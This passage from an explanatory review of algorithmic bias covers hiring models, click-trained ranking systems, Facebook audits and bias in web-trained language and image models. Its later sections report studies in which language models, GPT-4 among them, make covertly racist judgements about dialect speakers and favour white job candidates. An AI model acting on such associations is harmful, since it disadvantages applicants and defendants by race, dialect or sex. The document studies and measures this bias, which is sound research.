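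They then trained new models without the stated reasons and counted the Black people in the half with the highest predicted risk. As the simulated prejudice grew, this number fell when the label was contraband and rose with either of the other labels.

So the effect also appears in a finite, messy dataset with many features, which the theorems do not guarantee. But the simulation is weak evidence of how real officers behave. Rambachan and Roth created the prejudice themselves, in the form their theory assumes, and chose which cue to hide. The records also came from searches that real officers had decided to make, so any prejudice in those decisions was already in the data.

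### What happened when firms' own hiring data was used

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained their models only on interviewed applicants, to predict whether the company would hire them. They did not use the recruiter's decision as a label because it doesn't show whether the recruiter chose well.

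Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants and 9.4% of those the recruiters interviewed. A standard model, updated as new results came in, would have reduced their share of interviews to 4.2%. Rambachan and Roth predict reversal for the label this model used, so it might have been expected to select more of these applicants than the recruiters did.

However, recruiters seem to have lacked useful cues beyond the recorded data, which are one of the conditions for reversal. They never met the applicants and saw little that the data didn't contain. The firm also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been good at spotting promising people from unrecorded cues, applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in the interviews than those let through by a lenient one, but they didn't.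 Without such cues, prejudice can't make the interviewed members of a group look unusually strong.

Li and colleagues point to a different problem, which is that a standard model picks whoever looks best on past evidence and therefore tends to favour groups with a track record. It gives no credit for what the firm might learn by interviewing someone unusual. They compared it with an algorithm that does, which scores each applicant as

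score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for people whose combination of features is rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 4 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of about 14 and 18, so it picks the second. The result of that interview is added to the training data, which shrinks the bonus for similar applicants.

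| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants with similar records. This method works only if recruiters did not select on hidden cues, so the test with strict and lenient recruiters is relevant here too. The label is also imperfect because it records whom the company's interviewers and managers wanted, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that those people may have been prejudiced.

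The exploring algorithm used race, ethnicity and sex as features. Without them, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share, and its estimated hiring rate fell slightly. Black and Hispanic applicants had received some of their bonus because they were rare in the data. Hiding their race removed that reason to explore, but the algorithm could still use other features correlated with race, such as geography.

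### Why inconsistent recruiters can be useful

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, suggests that a model might also improve on the prejudiced recruiters it learns from because they are often inconsistent. When they don't act on their prejudice, members of a disadvantaged group get a chance to show what they can do.

Imagine that a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One would pass the interview with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, but the recruiter is prejudiced against the stronger candidate's group and usually picks the weaker one. Mood, the weather or a sports result sometimes tips the decision the other way. The company labels everyone who gets an offer as 1 and everyone else as 0, including those who never had an interview.

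Suppose the pass rates are 60% for the stronger group and 30% for the weaker one. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate 40% of the time, the offer rate is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the stronger group and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the weaker one. A model trained on these labels selects the stronger candidate every time. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only 20% of the time, the offer rates are 0.12 and 0.24, and the model always selects the weaker candidate. It then does worse than the recruiter, who picked the stronger candidate one time in five. With these pass rates, the model's choice switches when the recruiter picks the stronger candidate one-third of the time.

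Even when the model picks the right group, it underestimates that group's advantage. The stronger candidates are twice as likely to pass but appear only a third more likely to get an offer (0.24 versus 0.18). An earlier paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), argues that experts may be poor examples to learn from because they tend to be too consistent.

Cowgill ran an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict which applicants would get a job offer. Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and human screeners reviewed the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

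About half of the candidates the model chose got an interview without its help, and the draw raised that share by 30 percentage points. The screeners would have rejected these additional candidates. They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also more productive, as measured by the code they added and deleted. The model led to more hires of women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

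Cowgill attributes the gains to inconsistency among the screeners, but the section on the role of noise is blank in the March 2020 draft. The random draw is good evidence that the model chose better than the screeners, but much weaker evidence that their inconsistency was the reason.

These results are compatible with Rambachan and Roth's proof that a model inherits prejudice when people without an interview count as failures, because the comparisons differ. Rambachan and Roth compare a model trained on prejudiced decisions with one trained on less prejudiced decisions, while Cowgill compares a model with the people it would replace. A model can inherit prejudice against a group and still treat that group better than those people did. If the recruiter in the example had chosen at random, the stronger group's offer rate would have been 0.30 instead of 0.24, so prejudice lowered the group's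 score, but the model still treated the group better than the recruiter had.

Li and colleagues also compare models with recruiters, so their results do not directly test bias reversal either. Together, the two hiring studies show that a model trained on a company's past decisions can narrow or widen the opportunities its recruiters offered. The companies, labels and applicants all differed, and nobody has yet shown which difference mattered most.

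### Biased programmers or biased data?

Another explanation is that the bias comes from the people who write the software, most of whom are men. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?* by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same task. Each had to build an algorithm that predicted people's scores on a standard maths test from the sort of biographical facts found in a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. Around 80% of the engineers were attending a university training course, and the others were freelancers.

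Some engineers, chosen at random, received training data from a representative sample of people. The rest received data from a sample made unrepresentative by realistic selection problems. Some of this second group also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for selection. Because everyone in the study had taken the test, Cowgill and colleagues could check all 8.2 million predictions against real scores. A company that knows only about the people it hired could not do this.

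The training data was the main cause of biased predictions. The labels were test scores rather than anyone's opinion, so the choice of people for the sample was enough to cause the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to financial incentives when they had it.

Algorithms written by women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias were no less biased than those written by other engineers. But engineers of the same sex tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing random error rather than bias. The guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers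 who had received only the reminder.

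## How do clicks and other quick user behaviour carry prejudice into rankings?

Social media companies, shops and streaming services train their ranking systems on clicks, likes and the seconds a user spends on a video. This behaviour is much quicker than the decisions in hiring files and arrest records, which people had at least a little time to think about. Users don't mean it as a judgement about anyone, but people tend to favour others like themselves more when they act quickly than when they think first. The record of a click doesn't show how much thought went into it.

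### From behaviour to a ranking

Hundreds or thousands of new posts may be waiting when someone opens a social media app. Few companies simply show the newest posts first. Most train a model on past posts, with facts about the post, its author and the user as features, and the user's reaction as the label. The model predicts how likely the user is to react to each new post, and the app puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) cites a New York Times report that TikTok used a weighted average of predictions for likes, comments and how long the user would play the video.

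This method predicts exactly what the company cares about if it only wants reactions. But reactions are only a proxy for what people would like to see, and they can mislead in predictable ways. Search engines ran into this problem early, because people click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one would answer their question better. Clicks therefore partly reflect where the engine put each result. Researchers measured this "position bias" with eye tracking, and engineers then adjusted their ranking algorithms for it.

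### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the gap between choice and preference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that monitors what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, but it also stocks Doritos, which the owner can't resist and has always limited by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger bags, and more of them. It predicts the owner's behaviour very well, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The manufacturer doesn't benefit either, because it wanted owners to like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it.

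Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem. The designer's goal depends on a mental state, such as what somebody wants or knows, but the data contains only behaviour, so the designer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state. Similarly, a submarine's sonar records how long an echo takes to return. However many echoes it records, engineers can convert the times into distances only if they know the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity.

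For the same reason, more eating data doesn't help the pantry. Imagine that a 50-year-old and an 18-year-old athlete both finish a large bag every evening, and that only the older one regrets it. Their records will be identical even after ten years. A longer record makes it easier to predict what each of them will eat, but not whether they will regret it. Asking them would reveal that, and even a small survey could show which kinds of people tend to regret which foods. Suresh and Guttag's hiring model failed to improve with more data for a similar reason.

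Systems that imitate experts have the same problem. X-ray software usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's true condition is rarely on file. The designers want the radiologist's expertise, but a diagnosis also depends on how tired the radiologist was. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift (5 misread scans in 100 instead of 4, for example). If tired radiologists mostly overlook faint signs of disease, the software will learn to give those signs too little weight, and adding more scans labelled in the same way won't correct it. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

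This kind of error is easy to see in baseball because the rule book defines the correct call. The official strike zone is a rectangle, but umpires enforce a zone that is shorter, wider and roughly oval, so a robot umpire trained on their calls would enforce that zone too.

The argument depends on considered choices being a better guide to what people want than quick ones. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a breakfast buffet, where people take the doughnut if they choose quickly and the banana if they think it over. It treats the banana as the true preference, though someone who enjoys doughnuts might disagree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that no one can measure true preferences, and note that automatic responses usually serve people well and can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations. Ludwig, Mullainathan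 and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, use a more demanding standard, which is what people would choose after applying their most considered judgement to all the available information.

### A model of a hurried click

Agan and colleagues apply this reasoning to prejudice. In their model, the chance that a user clicks on a post is

1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = *u*(1 − *b* × *g*).

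This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here *u* is the post's value to the user, *g* is 1 if the author belongs to a different group from the user (an "out-group" author) and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the strength of the bias. Agan and colleagues assume that *b* is larger when people choose quickly, because psychological research has found that people need mental effort to hold back a first reaction. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether the best-known test of implicit bias predicts behaviour.

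| Value of the post to the user | Own-group author | Out-group author, *b* = 0.1 | Out-group author, *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| *u* = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *u* = −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the user values both authors' posts equally. The out-group post loses two percentage points when the user chooses carefully and the bias is small, and six when the user hurries and the bias is larger. A system that ranks posts by clicks will therefore put the out-group post lower than the user's own valuation would, and lower still if it learned from hurried clicks.

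The bottom row shows that the formula works as intended only when *u* is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *b* moves *u* towards zero, which makes a wanted post less attractive but an unwanted one more attractive. Under the model, prejudice then makes people click more often on out-group posts they dislike. This case is common, because *u* is negative whenever the click rate is below 50%, and people ignore most of what they scroll past. Subtracting a fixed penalty for out-group authors would avoid the problem, so the flaw in the formula doesn't refute the claim that hurry increases bias.

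### How averages spread and sharpen the gap

Nobody has clicked on a new post yet, so the ranking system has to predict its click rate from the average for similar posts. Agan and colleagues argue that this averaging makes the bias worse in two ways.

A model trained on clicks can spread bias to people who don't have it. Suppose that everyone values all posts at *u* = 1, but half of the users have a bias of 0.3 against out-group posts and the other half have none. Out-group posts get clicks from 67% of the first half and 73% of the second, or 70% overall. If none of the model's features separates the two kinds of user, it predicts 0.73 for own-group posts and 0.70 for out-group posts for every user, so unbiased users also see own-group posts first. In the same way, users' bias against some out-group posts can lower the predictions for all out-group posts. Commercial systems have much more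 data about each user, which should limit the effect but may not remove it.

Averaging also removes noise, which makes own-group posts rank higher more often. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary with a standard deviation of one point from factors available to the model and five points from factors that aren't. When one post is drawn at random from each group, the own-group post has the higher click rate about 56% of the time. The model's predictions leave out the five-point noise, so the own-group post has the higher prediction about 76% of the time. The average gap is still one point, but the ranking depends only on which prediction is higher.

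A gap is also easier to detect in the predictions than in the clicks. In simulated samples of 500 posts, the average p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, was 0.122 for clicks and 0.015 for predictions. But a model fitted to a small sample also learns gaps that arose by chance. With 1,000 of these simulated posts and no real difference between the groups, a test on the predictions would still find a significant gap about 70% of the time. Users would see the lopsided ranking, but it wouldn't show that anyone had been prejudiced.

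### The film experiments

To test whether hurry makes the bias worse, Agan and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose four films from a list of 42, and gave them a link to watch one of their choices. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, such as "Amanda A." The names suggested race and sex, and the researchers assigned them to the reviews at random, so the quality of the films couldn't explain a preference for some names.

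Subjects in the rushed group read that they had five minutes and that this was not much time, and they saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others read that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty, and they saw a slower clock. The first experiment had 981 subjects with roughly the racial mix of the United States. The second had 753 white men, which made it simpler to define each subject's own group.

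Agan and colleagues then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices from each experiment. The features included the film's rating, whether it was in the subject's favourite genre, and the race and sex of both the subject and the recommender. Both models ranked films for the same subjects, whose choices had not been used in training.

| Experiment | Condition | Extra chance of choosing an own-group recommendation | Own-group lead in the model's ranking |
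|---|---|---|---|
| First, mixed sample | Unrushed | 0.9 points | 1.0 places |
| First, mixed sample | Rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 places |
| Second, white men | Unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second, white men | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. Rushing people increased the own-group advantage in their choices by 2.1 percentage points (standard error 1.0), which is only just statistically significant. Nearly all of the change came from out-group recommendations. Unrushed subjects chose 18.2% of the films they saw recommended by the out-group, and rushed subjects chose 16.4%.

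In the second experiment, neither group of white men showed a statistically significant preference for own-group recommendations, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller among those who were rushed. The models still favoured own-group films, and the one trained on rushed choices favoured them more strongly. Agan and colleagues read this as an algorithm showing a bias too small to detect in the choices. The result could also be due to chance, because they trained only one model for each condition, and any accidental difference between the two groups would carry over into the rankings. The second experiment therefore adds little to the evidence that hurry makes people more biased.

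Perhaps the rush was too mild. In the first experiment, the rushed subjects took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7, so even a five-minute limit usually left time to spare. In *Automating Automaticity*, a registration of two larger online experiments, Agan (2025) says the team doesn't know how fast people must go before they feel stressed or act automatically. The rushed group would get five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other. Each experiment was to involve 1,600 white men, a sample meant to be large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size found in the first film experiment. A week earlier, Agan had registered a single experiment with 1,600 subjects and had not specified the rushed group's time limit. The team planned to run the two larger experiments in July 2025, but the registry entry lists no results.

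A third film experiment in the 2023 paper tested how a biased ranking affects the people who use it. All 757 subjects were white men in a rush. Half saw the films in random order, and half saw them in an order produced by the model trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. The model's order put own-group recommendations about eight places higher. The preference for own-group films was less than one point with the random order and around four points with the model's order, which is a form of bias amplification. People tend to start at the top of a list and stop when they have enough, so subjects who saw the model's order were less likely to reach the out-group recommendations.

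### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also looked for the effect on Facebook by comparing two of its ranking systems: News Feed, which orders posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, 300 people reported putting more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. The difference appeared on all nine measures and ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations. If hurried behaviour is the problem, News Feed should show more bias than People You May Know.

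In 2020, 662 American Facebook users joined video calls and shared their screens. Research assistants went through the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed, recorded each author's apparent race, and asked the user to rate every post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). For about 440 of these users, they did the same with 60 friend suggestions, but asked how familiar the user was with each person. The sample was young and mostly female, and about 40% of it was Asian.

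Among posts that users said they wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21). This shift is small in a list of 60, but it is about 70% as large as the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in how much the user wanted to see the post, and it recurs every time someone opens the app. Users' ratings did not differ significantly between own-group and out-group posts.

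In People You May Know, own-group suggestions appeared 0.24 places lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The results are compatible with an own-group advantage of at most about 0.19 places. But when Agan and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the American population, they estimated an advantage of 0.35 places, with a standard error of 0.45. This estimate is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as News Feed's.

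They repeated the audit in India with about 200 users, this time defining groups by religion. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher, with a standard error of 0.40, although these posts were not significantly more likely to appear in the first ten. The advantage in People You May Know was 0.15 places, again within the range of chance, but with the smaller sample they couldn't rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

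Agan and colleagues also suggest that American users' behaviour adds to the feed's bias. Own-group authors wrote 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the posts users had recently reacted to. These figures are hard to compare. Own-group authors wrote 60% of all the posts by people in the audit, so if users had reacted to them at random, about 60% of their reactions would still have gone to own-group posts. When only posts by people are counted, the audit's other figures put the own-group share of the first ten at about 63%, which suggests that the 50.5% also counts posts by companies in the total.

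### Other explanations for the Facebook results

Own-group posts may rank higher because Facebook favours posts by family, and relatives often belong to the same group. Agan and colleagues recorded how 120 American users knew each post's author. Among posts by non-relatives, own-group posts still appeared 1.16 places higher. Close friends could have a similar effect, since people may react to their posts more often and many friendships form within a group, but the published analysis separates out only family.

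A more serious possibility is that users overstated their ratings of other groups' posts out of politeness. Suppose a white user would privately give a Black friend's post a 3 but tells the research assistant 4. The audit then compares that post with own-group posts the user privately rates 4, and counts it as ranked too low even if Facebook's ranking perfectly matches the user's private preferences.

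Agan and colleagues reply that users didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They add that, to hide a bias, users would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts. These points make deliberate deception unlikely, but a user could still be slightly generous to out-group friends out of habit, without keeping a tally. They also argue that politeness should have distorted the results for People You May Know in the same way. This argument is weaker, because users there rated how familiar a person was and had little reason to misstate that out of politeness.

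The two systems also differ in ways other than how much thought users put in. One ranks posts by people and pages, many already connected to the user, while the other ranks possible new friends and may rely on different information, such as the number of friends two people share. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hurry as cleanly as the film experiments do, and that they don't know how Facebook's algorithms work internally. The different rating questions don't seem to explain the contrast, since own-group and out-group suggestions had almost the same average position, 30.4 and 30.3, before any adjustment for familiarity. But the audit covered only the first 60 suggestions, and the order of those names wouldn't show whether People You May Know had left some out-group members off the list altogether.

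## What do language and image models take over from what people have posted online?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text from the web, and image models on pictures from the web. Very few of the people who posted this material meant to teach a machine about women, old people or Black Americans, but a language model can still learn how writers describe these groups because that helps it predict words.

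### How predicting words teaches associations

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or a hidden one, in a huge number of sentences. Suppose the phrase "the nurse said that" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. A common penalty for each prediction is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is 0.69 if the model gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5, and 0.50 if it gives "she" 0.8 and "he" 0.2, which is the lowest possible average. Training therefore moves the model towards a probability of 0.8 for "she", although none of the 100 writers claimed that nursing is a woman's job.

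The association also spreads to words that rarely appear together. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector or word embedding, and training gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. "Midwife" and "nurse" both occur near "ward" and "patient", so what the model learns about one affects its predictions about the other.

An early paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), used word vectors to generate analogies for "she" and "he", including the one in its title, and asked ten people to judge whether each one reflected a stereotype. It also gave a hypothetical example in which a search engine using such vectors ranks John's web page above Mary's, though both are computer scientists and their pages are identical except for the names.

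### The word-embedding association test

Psychologists had been measuring similar associations in people since the 1990s with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone sorts words into paired categories. People who are faster when "female" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career" are said to associate women with family. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test to word vectors, which have no reaction times. They used vectors of 300 numbers per word, which other researchers had trained on about 840 billion words from the web.

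The test has four steps:

1. Choose two sets of target words, such as eight male and eight female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as eight about careers and eight about family.
2. For each name, find the average cosine between its vector and the career words, and subtract the average cosine with the family words. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
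3. Subtract the female names' average score from the male names' average, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. This gives the effect size.
4. Reshuffle the names into two new sets in every possible way, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This gives the p-value.

For example, suppose John scores 0.10, Paul 0.06, Lisa −0.03 and Amy −0.05. The averages are 0.08 for the men and −0.04 for the women, and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the effect size is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. Four names can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in six. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 possible divisions, so the p-value can be much smaller.

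| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with careers, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects in the two columns go in the same direction, but their sizes can't be compared, because one column describes differences between people and the other describes differences between words. Caliskan and colleagues got similar results from vectors trained on Google News, so the associations were not specific to one collection of text.

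The vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. A program that discards the association therefore also loses a fact about the labour market. Other associations have no such factual basis. European-American first names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would therefore rate a review lower if it mentioned an African-American name.

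A later paper, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), questions how much tests of this kind can show, because the word lists are usually short and many studies include no neutral words for comparison. Without neutral words, it is hard to tell whether a gap between two sets of names is larger than the gap between any two sets of words.

### Who writes the text, and who votes for it

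The web is an uneven sample of what people say, and developers train on only part of it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the sources that developers treat as good writing. Wikipedia has a persistent gender gap among its editors, few of whom live in rural areas. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in its English edition are American presidents, and only one, Queen Victoria, is a woman. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff.

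OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by collecting web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The voters were reacting to the links, not judging what a machine should learn from. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. The rule excluded any page that Reddit users had not shared or upvoted enough, however many other people read it.

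OpenAI never released the collection, but volunteers built a copy by the same method. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the copy's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times were the largest sources. So the upvote rule mostly favoured professional journalists, whose newsrooms were already unrepresentative.

### What a quality filter prefers

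OpenAI took most of the training text for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a filter to pick out the better pages. The filter was a small model trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages approved by Reddit users from random web pages by their words and phrases. It gave higher scores to pages that resembled the first group.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could match each one's address with census data. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

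They then compared schools. Articles scored higher if they came from cities, from larger schools, or from areas with expensive houses and many college graduates. Each effect was small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000, and another of the same size and type is in an entirely rural area where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Based on the published estimates, the urban school's average score would be about 13 points higher, with 7 points for location, 3 for education and 3 for house prices.

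The filter's scores didn't match other ideas of quality, which weakens the defence that it favoured newspapers from richer schools because they were better edited. News sites with poor records for accuracy scored about as well as reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored worse than fan fiction. For essays from English-language exams, the exam question affected the filter's score far more than human examiners' grades did.

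All the school features the study measured together explained only 14% of the variation in the schools' scores, and student journalism is an unusual kind of text. Gururangan and colleagues measured whose writing the filter gives low scores, but they did not train a language model on the filtered and unfiltered text to see what a model loses as a result.

### What a list of bad words removes

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines another common filter. It was used to clean C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages on which developers trained a language model called T5. The filter deleted every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

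The list deleted much more than pornography. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of these and found that many, including pages about same-sex marriage, contained nothing offensive or sexual.

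They also used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and census data, to estimate the dialect of each page.

| Estimated dialect of the page | Share deleted by the word list | Share of the pages that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other English | 7.2% | about 2% |

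The second column matters more than the first for what a model learns. If African American English made up 0.07% of the pages left after the list had deleted 42% of its pages, it made up only about 0.11% beforehand, so it would still be extremely rare without the list. Some of that rarity may be a measurement error, since a model built from tweets will classify a Black author's formal prose as white-aligned English. The rest must come from earlier steps, including who publishes web pages and which pages the archive collects.

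C4's pages are also unevenly spread across countries. Just over half of a sample were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, the sample had 340 from India, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of those countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Websites are often hosted abroad, so these figures probably understate how much people in those three countries write.

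Later developers changed the method but still discarded most of the web. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million web domains and scores addresses by the words in them. The filtering removed about half of all pages because they were not in English, and 24% of the rest for poor quality.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Rare text can still strongly influence a model. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a method from linguists, who play listeners the same message in two dialects and ask what the speaker is like. They gave short texts in African American English or Standardized American English to 12 versions of five language models, including T5, GPT-2 and GPT-4, without mentioning race. One set paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English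 with a Standardized American English translation. A typical prompt placed a tweet between "a person who says" and "tends to be", and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list.

The adjectives came from surveys that have asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. GPT-2, T5 and RoBERTa associated African American English most strongly with adjectives including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were all among the top five in the 1933 survey. But when Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favourable answers. GPT-4's associations were all positive when it was asked openly, but all negative for the dialect.

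The dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. The models linked speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of the standard dialect with jobs such as professor and economist. In a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the standard-dialect texts. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard-dialect texts.

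No court decides cases this way, and the gaps are a few percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of an association than of likely harm. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same results, so the models were not just reacting to any departure from standard English.

### Age and gender in pictures and text

Age bias is easier to check against facts than dialect prejudice. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared about 1.4 million online images and videos with American census data, which shows no clear age difference between working men and women. Women looked younger than men in almost every online source. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones, based on their real dates of birth.

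The gap in Google's images was wider for jobs with higher status and pay, but only very weakly, with correlations of around 0.1. The pattern in text was much stronger. In GPT-2, social roles that seemed more male also seemed older, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed the same tendency.

This differs from the historical bias in the image search for "CEO", where the pictures could match the real share of CEOs who are women. The photographs on IMDb may accurately record who gets film roles, but a model that learns women's ages from them will be wrong about the ages of women who work as accountants.

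Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect people. They asked 459 Americans to find images online and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had picked an image of a woman in the job guessed 1.75 years lower than people who had searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Those who had picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. The participants chose the pictures themselves, so people who already thought of a job as young and female may have picked pictures that matched that view.

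### Language models and job applicants

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names. The names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience.

ChatGPT then scored all the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and 30 extra years raised men's scores by about 1.2 points more than women's. Older men scored highest. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men, so an audit limited to recent graduates would have shown a preference for women.

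The scores don't show how ChatGPT would treat a man and a woman with the same résumé, because it had written different careers for them. The analysis controlled for name and occupation but not for everything else in the résumés, so part of the gap in scores could come from the experience ChatGPT had invented.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested eight models on 21 stereotypes. In one task, adapted from the association test, they gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels beside each. In one reply, GPT-4 put "girl" beside seven words, five of them from the arts and humanities, and "boy" beside seven others, five from science and mathematics. This reply's bias score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split.

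The score could mean only that GPT-4 has learned the stereotype, which can help it recognise prejudice. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions, by having models invent a Black and a white candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job, and it similarly favoured white names over Hispanic, Asian and Arabic ones. However, the models favoured gay candidates over straight ones, so they did not always favour the majority.

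| Study | Model | Task | Whom the results favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4 | Divide two jobs between two candidates | White candidates, for the higher-status job |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Five models | Match occupations to short texts | Speakers of the standard dialect, for prestigious jobs |
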